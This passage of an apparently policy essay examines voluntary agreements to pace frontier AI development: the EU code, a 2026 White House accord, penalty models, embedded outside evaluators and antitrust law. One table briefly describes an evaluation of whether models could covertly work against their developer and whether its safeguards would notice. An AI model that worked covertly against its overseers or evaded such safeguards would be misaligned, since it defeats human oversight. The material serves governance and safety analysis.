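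About 25 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed by 1 August, the day before the rules began to apply. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer signed.

By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the code's procedures but not the law's duties, so it is less of a free rider, if it is one at all, than an outsider to a voluntary pact would be. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaching those duties. The code is a useful model for a member benefit because it gives members an easier way to meet duties that every company has anyway, so governments don't have to pay companies to join. But those duties are mostly about assessing and reducing risk, and none requires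 a company to slow down to match its rivals. Nobody knows whether as many companies would have signed if one did.

xAI's partial signature raises a practical problem for anyone drafting a threshold. If a developer accepts the chapter on audits but not the one on training limits, the text has to state whether it counts as a signatory. The simplest answer is to give each chapter its own threshold, much as Bagnoli and Lipman proposed separate rounds of pledges for each extra streetlight.

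### Six signatures and a December deadline

The White House accord of September 2026 came together much faster than the European code. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) traces it to a state dinner the week before, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped bring in the other AI companies.

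The text fits on one page. According to Hindustan Times, each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into systems by itself.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
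4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports.

Only five AI developers and Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Because the accord has no participation threshold, this did not change what the six signatories had promised. Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use, so their absence would matter more for a pacing agreement than it does for this accord.

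President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had said two weeks earlier that they would admit outside evaluators. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. That description is fair, and the need for such broad agreement probably explains why the accord commits companies to so little.

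The government has done something with the accord since then. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, had the news first). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

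| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates make the accord easier to judge. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies write their own minimum standards. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "will aim" to have the board committees meet. A company could meet every deadline without changing how fast it trains its models.

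### Why the factory agreement lasted

The Bangladesh Accord has lasted longest of these pacts with its main duties intact. It differed from the others in several ways:

| Pact | Shock just before it | Who can enforce it | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | More than 1,100 deaths | Unions, through arbitration | A public break with the unions at each renewal |
| Free State Project | None | Nobody | Nothing |
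| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The sudden success of ChatGPT | Nobody | Some embarrassment |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | Nobody | Some embarrassment |
| EU code of practice | None | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Having to show compliance another way |
| White House accord, 2026 | AI agents breaking into other companies' systems | Nobody | A seat at the meetings that set standards |

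The comparison can't prove which advantage mattered most, because the one clear success had all of them. The sequence of events in Bangladesh gives some clues. The shock got brands to sign, but it can't have kept them in for years afterwards. Legal liability is a more likely reason they stayed, and the brands' attempt to get rid of it in 2021 suggests that it constrained them.

Liability also works only if somebody wants to enforce it. The unions had a strong reason to bring cases because they had members inside the factories. The AI pacts have no such party. Their signatories made promises to a government or to each other, and the present US government praises self-policing. Rival developers could sue one another under a contract, but they might overlook each other's breaches if they all found the rules a nuisance. An agreement could instead allow cases to be brought by an outsider with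 something at stake, such as an employees' association, an insurer or a government that is a large customer.

The brands had another advantage over AI developers, because most of the work fell on the factory owners. As customers, the brands could take their orders elsewhere if an owner refused to make repairs. A developer that joins a pacing agreement has to restrain itself. Businesses and governments that buy AI models are in the brands' position and could insist that their suppliers join, but so far there is little sign of them doing so.

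None of these pacts held its members to a promise that required them to give up a large part of their main business. The bankers' alliance came closest to requiring this, and it collapsed when membership became a political liability. A pacing agreement would require a larger sacrifice, so its drafters should not expect good intentions to be enough to keep members in compliance.

But they can prepare as the unions did. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 alarmed the industry but killed nobody, and the pact that followed was closer to the retailers' vague plan after the Tazreen fire than to the Accord. After a worse incident, companies may be willing, for a few weeks, to sign something stricter. The agreement would have to be drafted by then, with the threshold, auditor and arbitrator already specified.

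## Whether members can check one another, and what follows a breach

A participation threshold can make it safe to sign an agreement, but it gives nobody a reason to comply afterwards. In the six-developer example with a threshold of six, each developer gets 8 if all six follow the rules, but a developer that signs and secretly breaks them gets 15. The members therefore need a way to detect cheating and a penalty that makes it unprofitable, and developers that intend to comply must be willing to accept both.

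### How large the penalty should be

In a simple model from August 2026, joining and complying are separate problems. Its author reports no formal training in game theory, but the algebra is easy to check. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Staying outside has a payoff of zero, and the other payoffs are illustrative numbers that could represent billions of euros.

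| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of membership | 0.48 |
| *C* | Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| *G* | Extra gain from cheating | 0.35 |
| *H* | Cost of hiding the cheating | 0.10 |
| *p* | A cheat's chance of a penalty | 50% |
| *q* | An honest member's chance of a wrongful penalty | 6% |
| *F* | Size of the penalty | To be chosen |

An honest member can expect *V* − *C* − *qF*, and a cheat can expect *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*. Two conditions follow:

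- Complying beats cheating if *F* is greater than (*G* + *C* − *H*) / (*p* − *q*), which is 0.45 / 0.44, or about 1.02.
- Joining honestly beats staying outside if *F* is less than (*V* − *C*) / *q*, which is 0.28 / 0.06, or about 4.67.

A penalty below 1.02 doesn't deter cheats, and one above 4.67 scares off honest developers, who might have to pay it by mistake.

The value of membership also depends on coverage, the share of frontier capacity that is inside the agreement and that inspectors can credibly verify. In the model, this value is 0.80 times coverage, so the 0.48 assumes 60% coverage. The author chooses a penalty of 1.46, which makes complying better than cheating and better than staying outside by the same margin. At that penalty, honest membership is worthwhile only if coverage exceeds 36%. With a penalty of 4, the minimum would rise to 55%. Drafters who want harsh penalties may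 therefore also need a higher participation threshold.

The inputs are made up, so the exact limits mean little. The more useful result is that a penalty can both deter cheating and keep honest developers in only if cheats are sufficiently more likely than honest members to receive it. In this example, they must be at least 2.6 times as likely. If inspectors caught only 15% of cheats and wrongly penalised 6% of honest members, no penalty would do both. The only remedies would then be to improve inspection, make membership more valuable or make compliance less burdensome.

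The model probably makes joining look too easy. It sets an outsider's payoff at zero however many others have joined, but a free rider benefits from their restraint. If an outsider gained 0.2 that way, the largest penalty that honest developers would accept would fall from 4.67 to 1.33.

### Penalties only for those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether penalties should apply to every unsafe developer or only to those that had promised to be safe. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. In the main example, a developer that ignores them moves 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

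At that speed, the two developers do better by both being unsafe if the risk of disaster is below 33%, and by both being safe if it is higher. But developers that copy whichever strategy is earning most settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they tend to be unsafe even though they would do better if both were safe.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both make it, a participation threshold of two out of two. If one then cheats, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty, but its rival usually races too, so the refuser can't free-ride.

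This arrangement did better than penalising all unsafe development. When the risk was between 33% and 78%, it made unsafe behaviour less common, especially if punishment was weak or left the punisher much worse off. At lower risks, it let developers take chances that benefited them both, which a blanket penalty often discouraged.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The race is short, and the final prize is far larger than any profit along the way. Only the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster, so a 30% chance of one counts as acceptable in the model. If the disaster also harmed the public, penalising everyone would look much better. Han and colleagues report that they reached similar conclusions for more than two developers in earlier work on the basic race, without promises, except that the range in which developers act safely without prompting disappears as their number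 grows.

The model also assumes that cheating comes to light after each round. Real developers do much of their work where rivals can't see it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's three-step plan, are the most direct way to see that work. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

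Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

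| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
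| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A gap that thezvi identifies is more serious for a pacing agreement. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what an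 agreement's auditor would most need to check.

Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having a company's staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic already keeps what the METR team sees from other METR staff, even those who work with the company on other projects. These protections are reasonable for one company, but members of an agreement need to know whether their rivals are meeting the same standard, and separate teams that can't share findings will find that hard to judge.

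A common auditor could write a single test and have separate teams apply it. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, with access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also checked each other directly. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested only models that were already public, and a developer could cheat on a pacing agreement with models it hadn't released.

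Good access may not be enough if reviewers have too much to read. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

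### Which duties an auditor could verify

Drafters can make checking much easier by choosing duties that leave clear evidence.

| Duty | Evidence | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a public release | The release date | Anyone can see it |
| Keep training runs below a set size | Chip, electricity and cloud records | Fairly easy for an auditor who can see the records |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Logs of who used the model and for what | Requires an evaluator inside the company |
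| Limit the use of AI to improve AI | The daily work of researchers and AI agents | Hard |
| Limit improvements in training methods | The results of many small experiments | Very hard |

An auditor could check large training runs by comparing the developer's logs with the records of its chip, electricity and cloud suppliers. But a bill doesn't show whether the chips were used to train a model, run experiments or serve customers. A developer could also split its training into smaller runs, which the auditor would have to add up.

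The duties that are easiest to check may do the least to slow progress. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Much of that help came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

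Even if Anthropic had delayed every release and kept its training compute growing at the old rate, it would therefore probably still have sped up considerably. A direct limit on the pace of progress would have covered the acceleration. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so METR couldn't have told whether Anthropic had complied with a limit of twice the old pace.

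Other members would also have had to take METR's word for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, and an even stronger reason to keep them from competitors. Members of an agreement would probably have to settle for an auditor's verdict, so they would need to choose the auditor together.

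Relying instead on each company's own reports looks worse. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic was not necessarily dishonest, since METR considers much of the evidence ambiguous. But a member that judges its own compliance will tend to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

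### How long a cheat would need

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country's "breakout time", how long it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to notice a breach and respond. A proposal from September 2026 would use breakout time to set a limit on how capable AI models may become during a pause.

Under the proposal, members would stop at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can build its own successors without human help or AI that could enable attacks with biological weapons. The aim is to be sure of at least one year, but the proposal sets the margin at two to three because any estimate could be badly wrong.

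Catching a breach in time is harder with AI than with uranium enrichment because each better model speeds up the research that leads to the next. A model that is 80% of the way to a dangerous level may be safe on its own but leave very little time to catch a member that cheats. Members could regain some of that time by reducing how many chips each developer may hold. They would also lower the permitted level of capability if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method.

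According to the proposal, AI may be able to improve itself fully within one or two years. A breakout time of two to three years would therefore require developers to give up capabilities they already have, and the proposal suggests destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. Few developers would sign an agreement that required this, and no one can measure breakout time with much confidence.

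The idea is still useful for setting deadlines in a less drastic agreement. Suppose an auditor needs 11 weeks to establish a breach, the same time METR spent on Anthropic, and an arbitrator needs another four to rule on it. If a cheating member could gain a decisive lead within those 15 weeks, the penalty would come too late, and the members would need faster inspections or a stricter limit.

### When a member breaks the rules

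An agreement could respond to a breach in stages, with an independent arbitrator deciding when to move to the next one:

1. Correction: the auditor reports the problem to all members and sets a deadline for fixing it. Refusing to let the auditor in also counts as a breach, since otherwise a cheat could simply refuse.
2. A fine: the member pays more the longer the breach lasts. Members could deposit the money with a third party when they join, so that nobody has to collect it later.
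3. Loss of member benefits: the member loses its access to shared research or contracts but remains bound by its duties.
4. Suspension: everyone's duties stop if too few members are still complying.

The fine has to be large to deter cheating. In the six-developer example, secretly breaking the rules is worth 7. If cheats have a 50% chance of being fined and honest members a 6% chance, as in the August model, the fine must be more than 15.9, about twice what each member gains when everybody complies.

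Losing member benefits is a weaker deterrent. Membership is worth only 0.48 in the August model, less than half of the smallest penalty that works, so the threat of losing it would deter cheating only if inspectors caught nearly every cheat. Expelling a member that cheats would usually be a mistake, because that member would then be free to race openly.

Suspending everyone's duties is the harshest response. It could let one breach end the whole agreement, and a false accusation could trigger it even when nobody has cheated. If each of six honest members independently has a 6% chance of being falsely accused, there is a 31% chance that at least one will be. Under a rule that ended the agreement at the first finding of a breach, an honest member's expected result would fall from 8 to about 5.5. A secret cheat could also expect about 5.5, so the rule would barely discourage cheating.

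The members might also decide not to carry out the threat, since five developers still gain by continuing without the sixth. A cheat that expects them to continue has little to fear from a suspension clause. If an agreement has only four members and one cheats, the other three lose 1 each if they continue, so they would want to stop. Extra members therefore help an agreement survive a breach but make the threat of suspension less believable, so the agreement has to rely more on fines to deter cheating.

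A better rule would treat a member in serious breach as an outsider. If the remaining members still met the participation threshold, their duties would continue and the cheat would pay its fine. If they didn't, their duties would pause until the arbitrator confirmed that the cheat was complying again. A treaty between two parties can't continue without one of them. The United States accused Russia of breaking their ban on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew in 2019, which ended the treaty.

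A notice period for leaving would help prevent a rush of departures like the one from the bankers' alliance. The evaluators should stay until the notice period ends, because a departing member could otherwise start racing as soon as it gave notice.

The notice period for withdrawal shouldn't be too long. METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. If a rival broke the agreement and progressed that fast, a 12-month notice period would keep honest members bound while the rival got far ahead. The agreement could allow a much shorter notice period after another member's confirmed breach. That would give a member that regretted joining a reason to accuse its rivals, so only a ruling by the arbitrator should shorten the notice period.

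## Whether competitors may lawfully agree

The auditors, deposits and fines that enforce an agreement also make it easier to attack in court. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that features such as verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work but would also help to prove an illegal agreement between competitors. A well-designed pause is therefore riskier under US antitrust law than a vague one that each developer can abandon, which is fairly safe.

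### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without weighing their benefits, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output.

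An agreement on when to train or release models looks like a limit on output, because customers would get weaker models or wait longer for better ones. Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement could well fall under the per se rule. According to Holland & Knight, a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable.

The US government has treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust offence before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A judge might care that the carmakers held back equipment that would have made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would hold back products until they were safer. But in both cases rivals agree to innovate more slowly than they would if they competed.

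Courts make an exception for businesses that can't exist without some agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams have to agree on some things to have a league. The Court still struck the limit down. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to use this exception.

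If the agreement turns out to be unlawful, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one member. If a slowdown cost subscribers $1 billion, the smallest of the six developers could have to pay $3 billion. Executives can in theory go to prison, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes.

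### Whether safety is a defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition harmed the public. AI developers who defend an agreement by saying that racing makes their products dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

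Developers might do better with an argument about how the market works. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition, because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims. AI customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe either, so common safety tests could help them compare products. But this argument supports common tests much better than it supports a slowdown, which would mainly benefit people who would suffer in a catastrophe, whether or not they were AI customers.

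Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. One of the antitrust experts canvassed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagrees, arguing that weighing safety against competition is beyond the antitrust agencies' expertise and that doing it once would open the door to every other social goal. Under *Professional Engineers*, the second view is the better guide to what a court would do. In either case, a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation before they knew whether the agreement was lawful.

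### When a conditional promise becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a company that slows down by itself. In Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the lawyer Arman Oruc illustrates the distinction with petrol stations. A station may copy the price across the street, but its owner may not tell the rival of a plan to charge the same and ask whether the rival will stick to that price.

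Stop the AI Race wants every chief executive to promise to pause if all the others do. That is uncomfortably similar to the promises toy makers made in the 1990s, when the retailer Toys "R" Us wanted them to stop selling their best products to discount warehouse clubs. None wanted to give up those sales while its rivals kept them, so the retailer passed assurances between them that each would hold back if the others did. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another, and the condition that the others also hold back was evidence against them.

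Making the promise in public doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 2004 Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that it would raise its prices, and would return to a price war if its only rival didn't do the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated the call as an invitation to collude. It used a different law, under which such an invitation can be illegal even if the rival doesn't accept, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI company's chief executive who publicly offered to pause development if rivals did too could face a similar complaint, even if none of them replied.

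Parallel promises are legally safer if each company decides independently. Anthropic's conditional commitments are a fairly good model because they depend mainly on what its rivals do about safety, rather than on what they promise. This is closer to a shop matching a competitor's price on its own than to the two shops agreeing on one. But it gives rivals less assurance, and providing assurance was the reason for making the promise conditional.

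A participation threshold also raises a problem of timing. Under the Sherman Act the agreement is itself the offence, and prosecutors needn't show that anybody has acted on it. Signatories could reply that they have agreed to nothing until the threshold is met, which sounds more plausible when one developer of six has signed than when five have. No court appears to have ruled on such a pact. The developers' subscribers would have trouble claiming damages before the agreement takes effect, since they would have lost nothing yet, but they could still ask a judge to block it.

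The other problem is the share of the market that the agreement affects, which courts consider under the rule of reason. An agreement between two small developers to slow down hardly affects customers, who can go elsewhere. But if an agreement takes effect only once its members hold two-thirds of frontier compute, customers will have few alternatives when it does. The broad coverage that protects members from their competitors therefore also strengthens the legal case against them.

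### Four executives and four subscribers

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026, six days after the four companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This restates the rule from *Professional Engineers*.

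According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the coordination to July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement.

SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, and the court does not appear to have decided yet whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement.

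The subscribers' claim looks weak on the public facts. The executives praised an essay, but none promised the others that they would delay anything. The subscribers must also show that they got less for their money because of an agreement, and the delays so far have been short and decided by each company independently.

A ruling by another judge of the same court shows how that could change. Three companies that make more than 91% of the world's DRAM, a common type of memory chip, are accused in a lawsuit of cutting supply together. They said they had merely watched one another, as rivals do. An appeals court accepted that kind of answer from the same companies in 2022, in a case about earlier cuts. On 14 November 2026 Judge Noël Wise let the new case proceed and compared their conduct to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix,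 Micron Moves Ahead*. If AI developers began to delay their models by similar amounts soon after talking to each other, a judge could infer that they had agreed to do so, even if they had signed nothing.

### How insurers left their climate alliance

Climate alliances are the nearest parallel, and they suggest that the risk of a lawsuit can be enough to break up an agreement. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, had about 30 members that promised to cut the emissions linked to their policies. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left within weeks. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets that summer and closed in 2024. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance faced similar threats and closed a year later.

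No court had found the insurers' alliance illegal. For companies with a large American business, the prospect of fighting several states was enough.

A closer parallel is the lawsuit that Texas and ten other states filed in November 2024 against the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the managers had used their shares in coal companies to push all those companies to produce less. The states cited the managers' membership of climate groups as evidence. In 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC supported the states' legal arguments, and a judge let most of the case go ahead. A pacing agreement would also cut output for the sake of the public, and the developers would have agreed to this in writing.

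This kind of pressure depends on who is in office. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation within weeks, then dropped it in early 2020. AI developers that slowed down against a president's wishes could expect a similar investigation, whether or not their agreement broke the law.

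### Who can give permission

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By 7 October, according to Law360, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

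Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they were discussing different things. Developers would probably need a waiver to agree to hold back their models, but probably not to share information about dangerous flaws.

Officials have mostly sided with Altman. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a pacing agreement would require.

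The Chamber's experts mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, which currently offer hardly any. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this and asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the next version. The agencies were still working on that version in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

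The available routes differ in what they allow and in whom they stop from suing:

| Route | Could it cover a slowdown? | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No; it excludes most limits on members' other research | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages if the venture notifies the government |
| Justice Department business review letter | Yes, if the department agreed | The department says it does not intend to sue; states and customers still can |
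| New agency guidelines | Yes, in principle | They bind no court, but judges may find them persuasive |
| Asking the government to act | Only the asking | Strong protection against everyone |
| Standards from an independent body | Safety tests, yes; the pace of research, doubtful | Usually the rule of reason; the damages limit covers the body and not the companies |
| Act of Congress | Yes | Against everyone, as far as the text goes |

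The most important difference in the table is between a promise by the executive branch not to sue and immunity authorised by Congress, though both may be called a "waiver". The executive's promise can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval was no defence unless Congress had authorised it. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories no immunity, and government mediation of the sort Amodei suggested wouldn't either.

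Companies may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their competitors. That should protect the July statement, which asked the government to act. But companies may not jointly stop work to pressure the government. Court-appointed defence lawyers in Washington tried this in 1983, refusing new cases until the city raised their pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1990.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because developers that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. The Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections may make such a law more likely, though President Trump could still veto it. A court could also order developers to stop. On 12 November several nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the nonprofits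 won, which would be surprising, the companies could all stop without having agreed to anything. Anthropic and its rivals also face a separate lawsuit for allegedly slowing down.

### What European law would allow

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. In cases about pricing algorithms, the Commission considers coordinated conduct or an exchange of information enough to break the ban, even without a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Matching public promises are therefore probably no safer in Europe.

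The European Commission has also punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid in diesel cars, so that none of their cars would clean its exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

But European law has a written exception that Section 1 lacks. Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions, and the companies have to prove all four:

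1. It brings real benefits, such as better products or technical progress. Developers would need evidence that slowing down makes AI safer, and nobody has measured by how much.
2. Consumers get a fair share of those benefits. This is easier for AI than for many environmental agreements, because so many of the people a catastrophe would harm also use AI.
3. The restriction is indispensable. Here a participation threshold might help, since members could argue that none of them would have slowed down alone.
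4. Competition survives. The Commission accepts that an agreement can cover a whole industry if its members still compete hard on something important, such as price.

In 2023 the Commission added guidelines on sustainability agreements, with a safe harbour for common standards. To qualify, companies must be free to stay out, as they would be in an opt-in agreement. The members must also either have no more than 20% of the market between them or avoid any significant rise in price or fall in quality. A pact among frontier developers would exceed the 20% limit, and would probably reduce quality significantly because models would be weaker and released later. It would have to rely on Article 101(3), where the third condition looks hardest to meet. The Commission could argue that the EU AI Act already deals with the danger.

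### Safety rules that keep rivals out

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, made the "moat-digging" remark about the companies' request. He said, as a personal opinion, that companies that ask for regulation are asking for barriers to entry, and that if they also want permission to coordinate, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse.

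One past case gives the critics some support. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that an independent fire-safety body might approve plastic conduit in its model building code. They packed the annual meeting with new members, who voted the proposal down. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable. So an independent body is a good answer only if the incumbents can't take over its votes.

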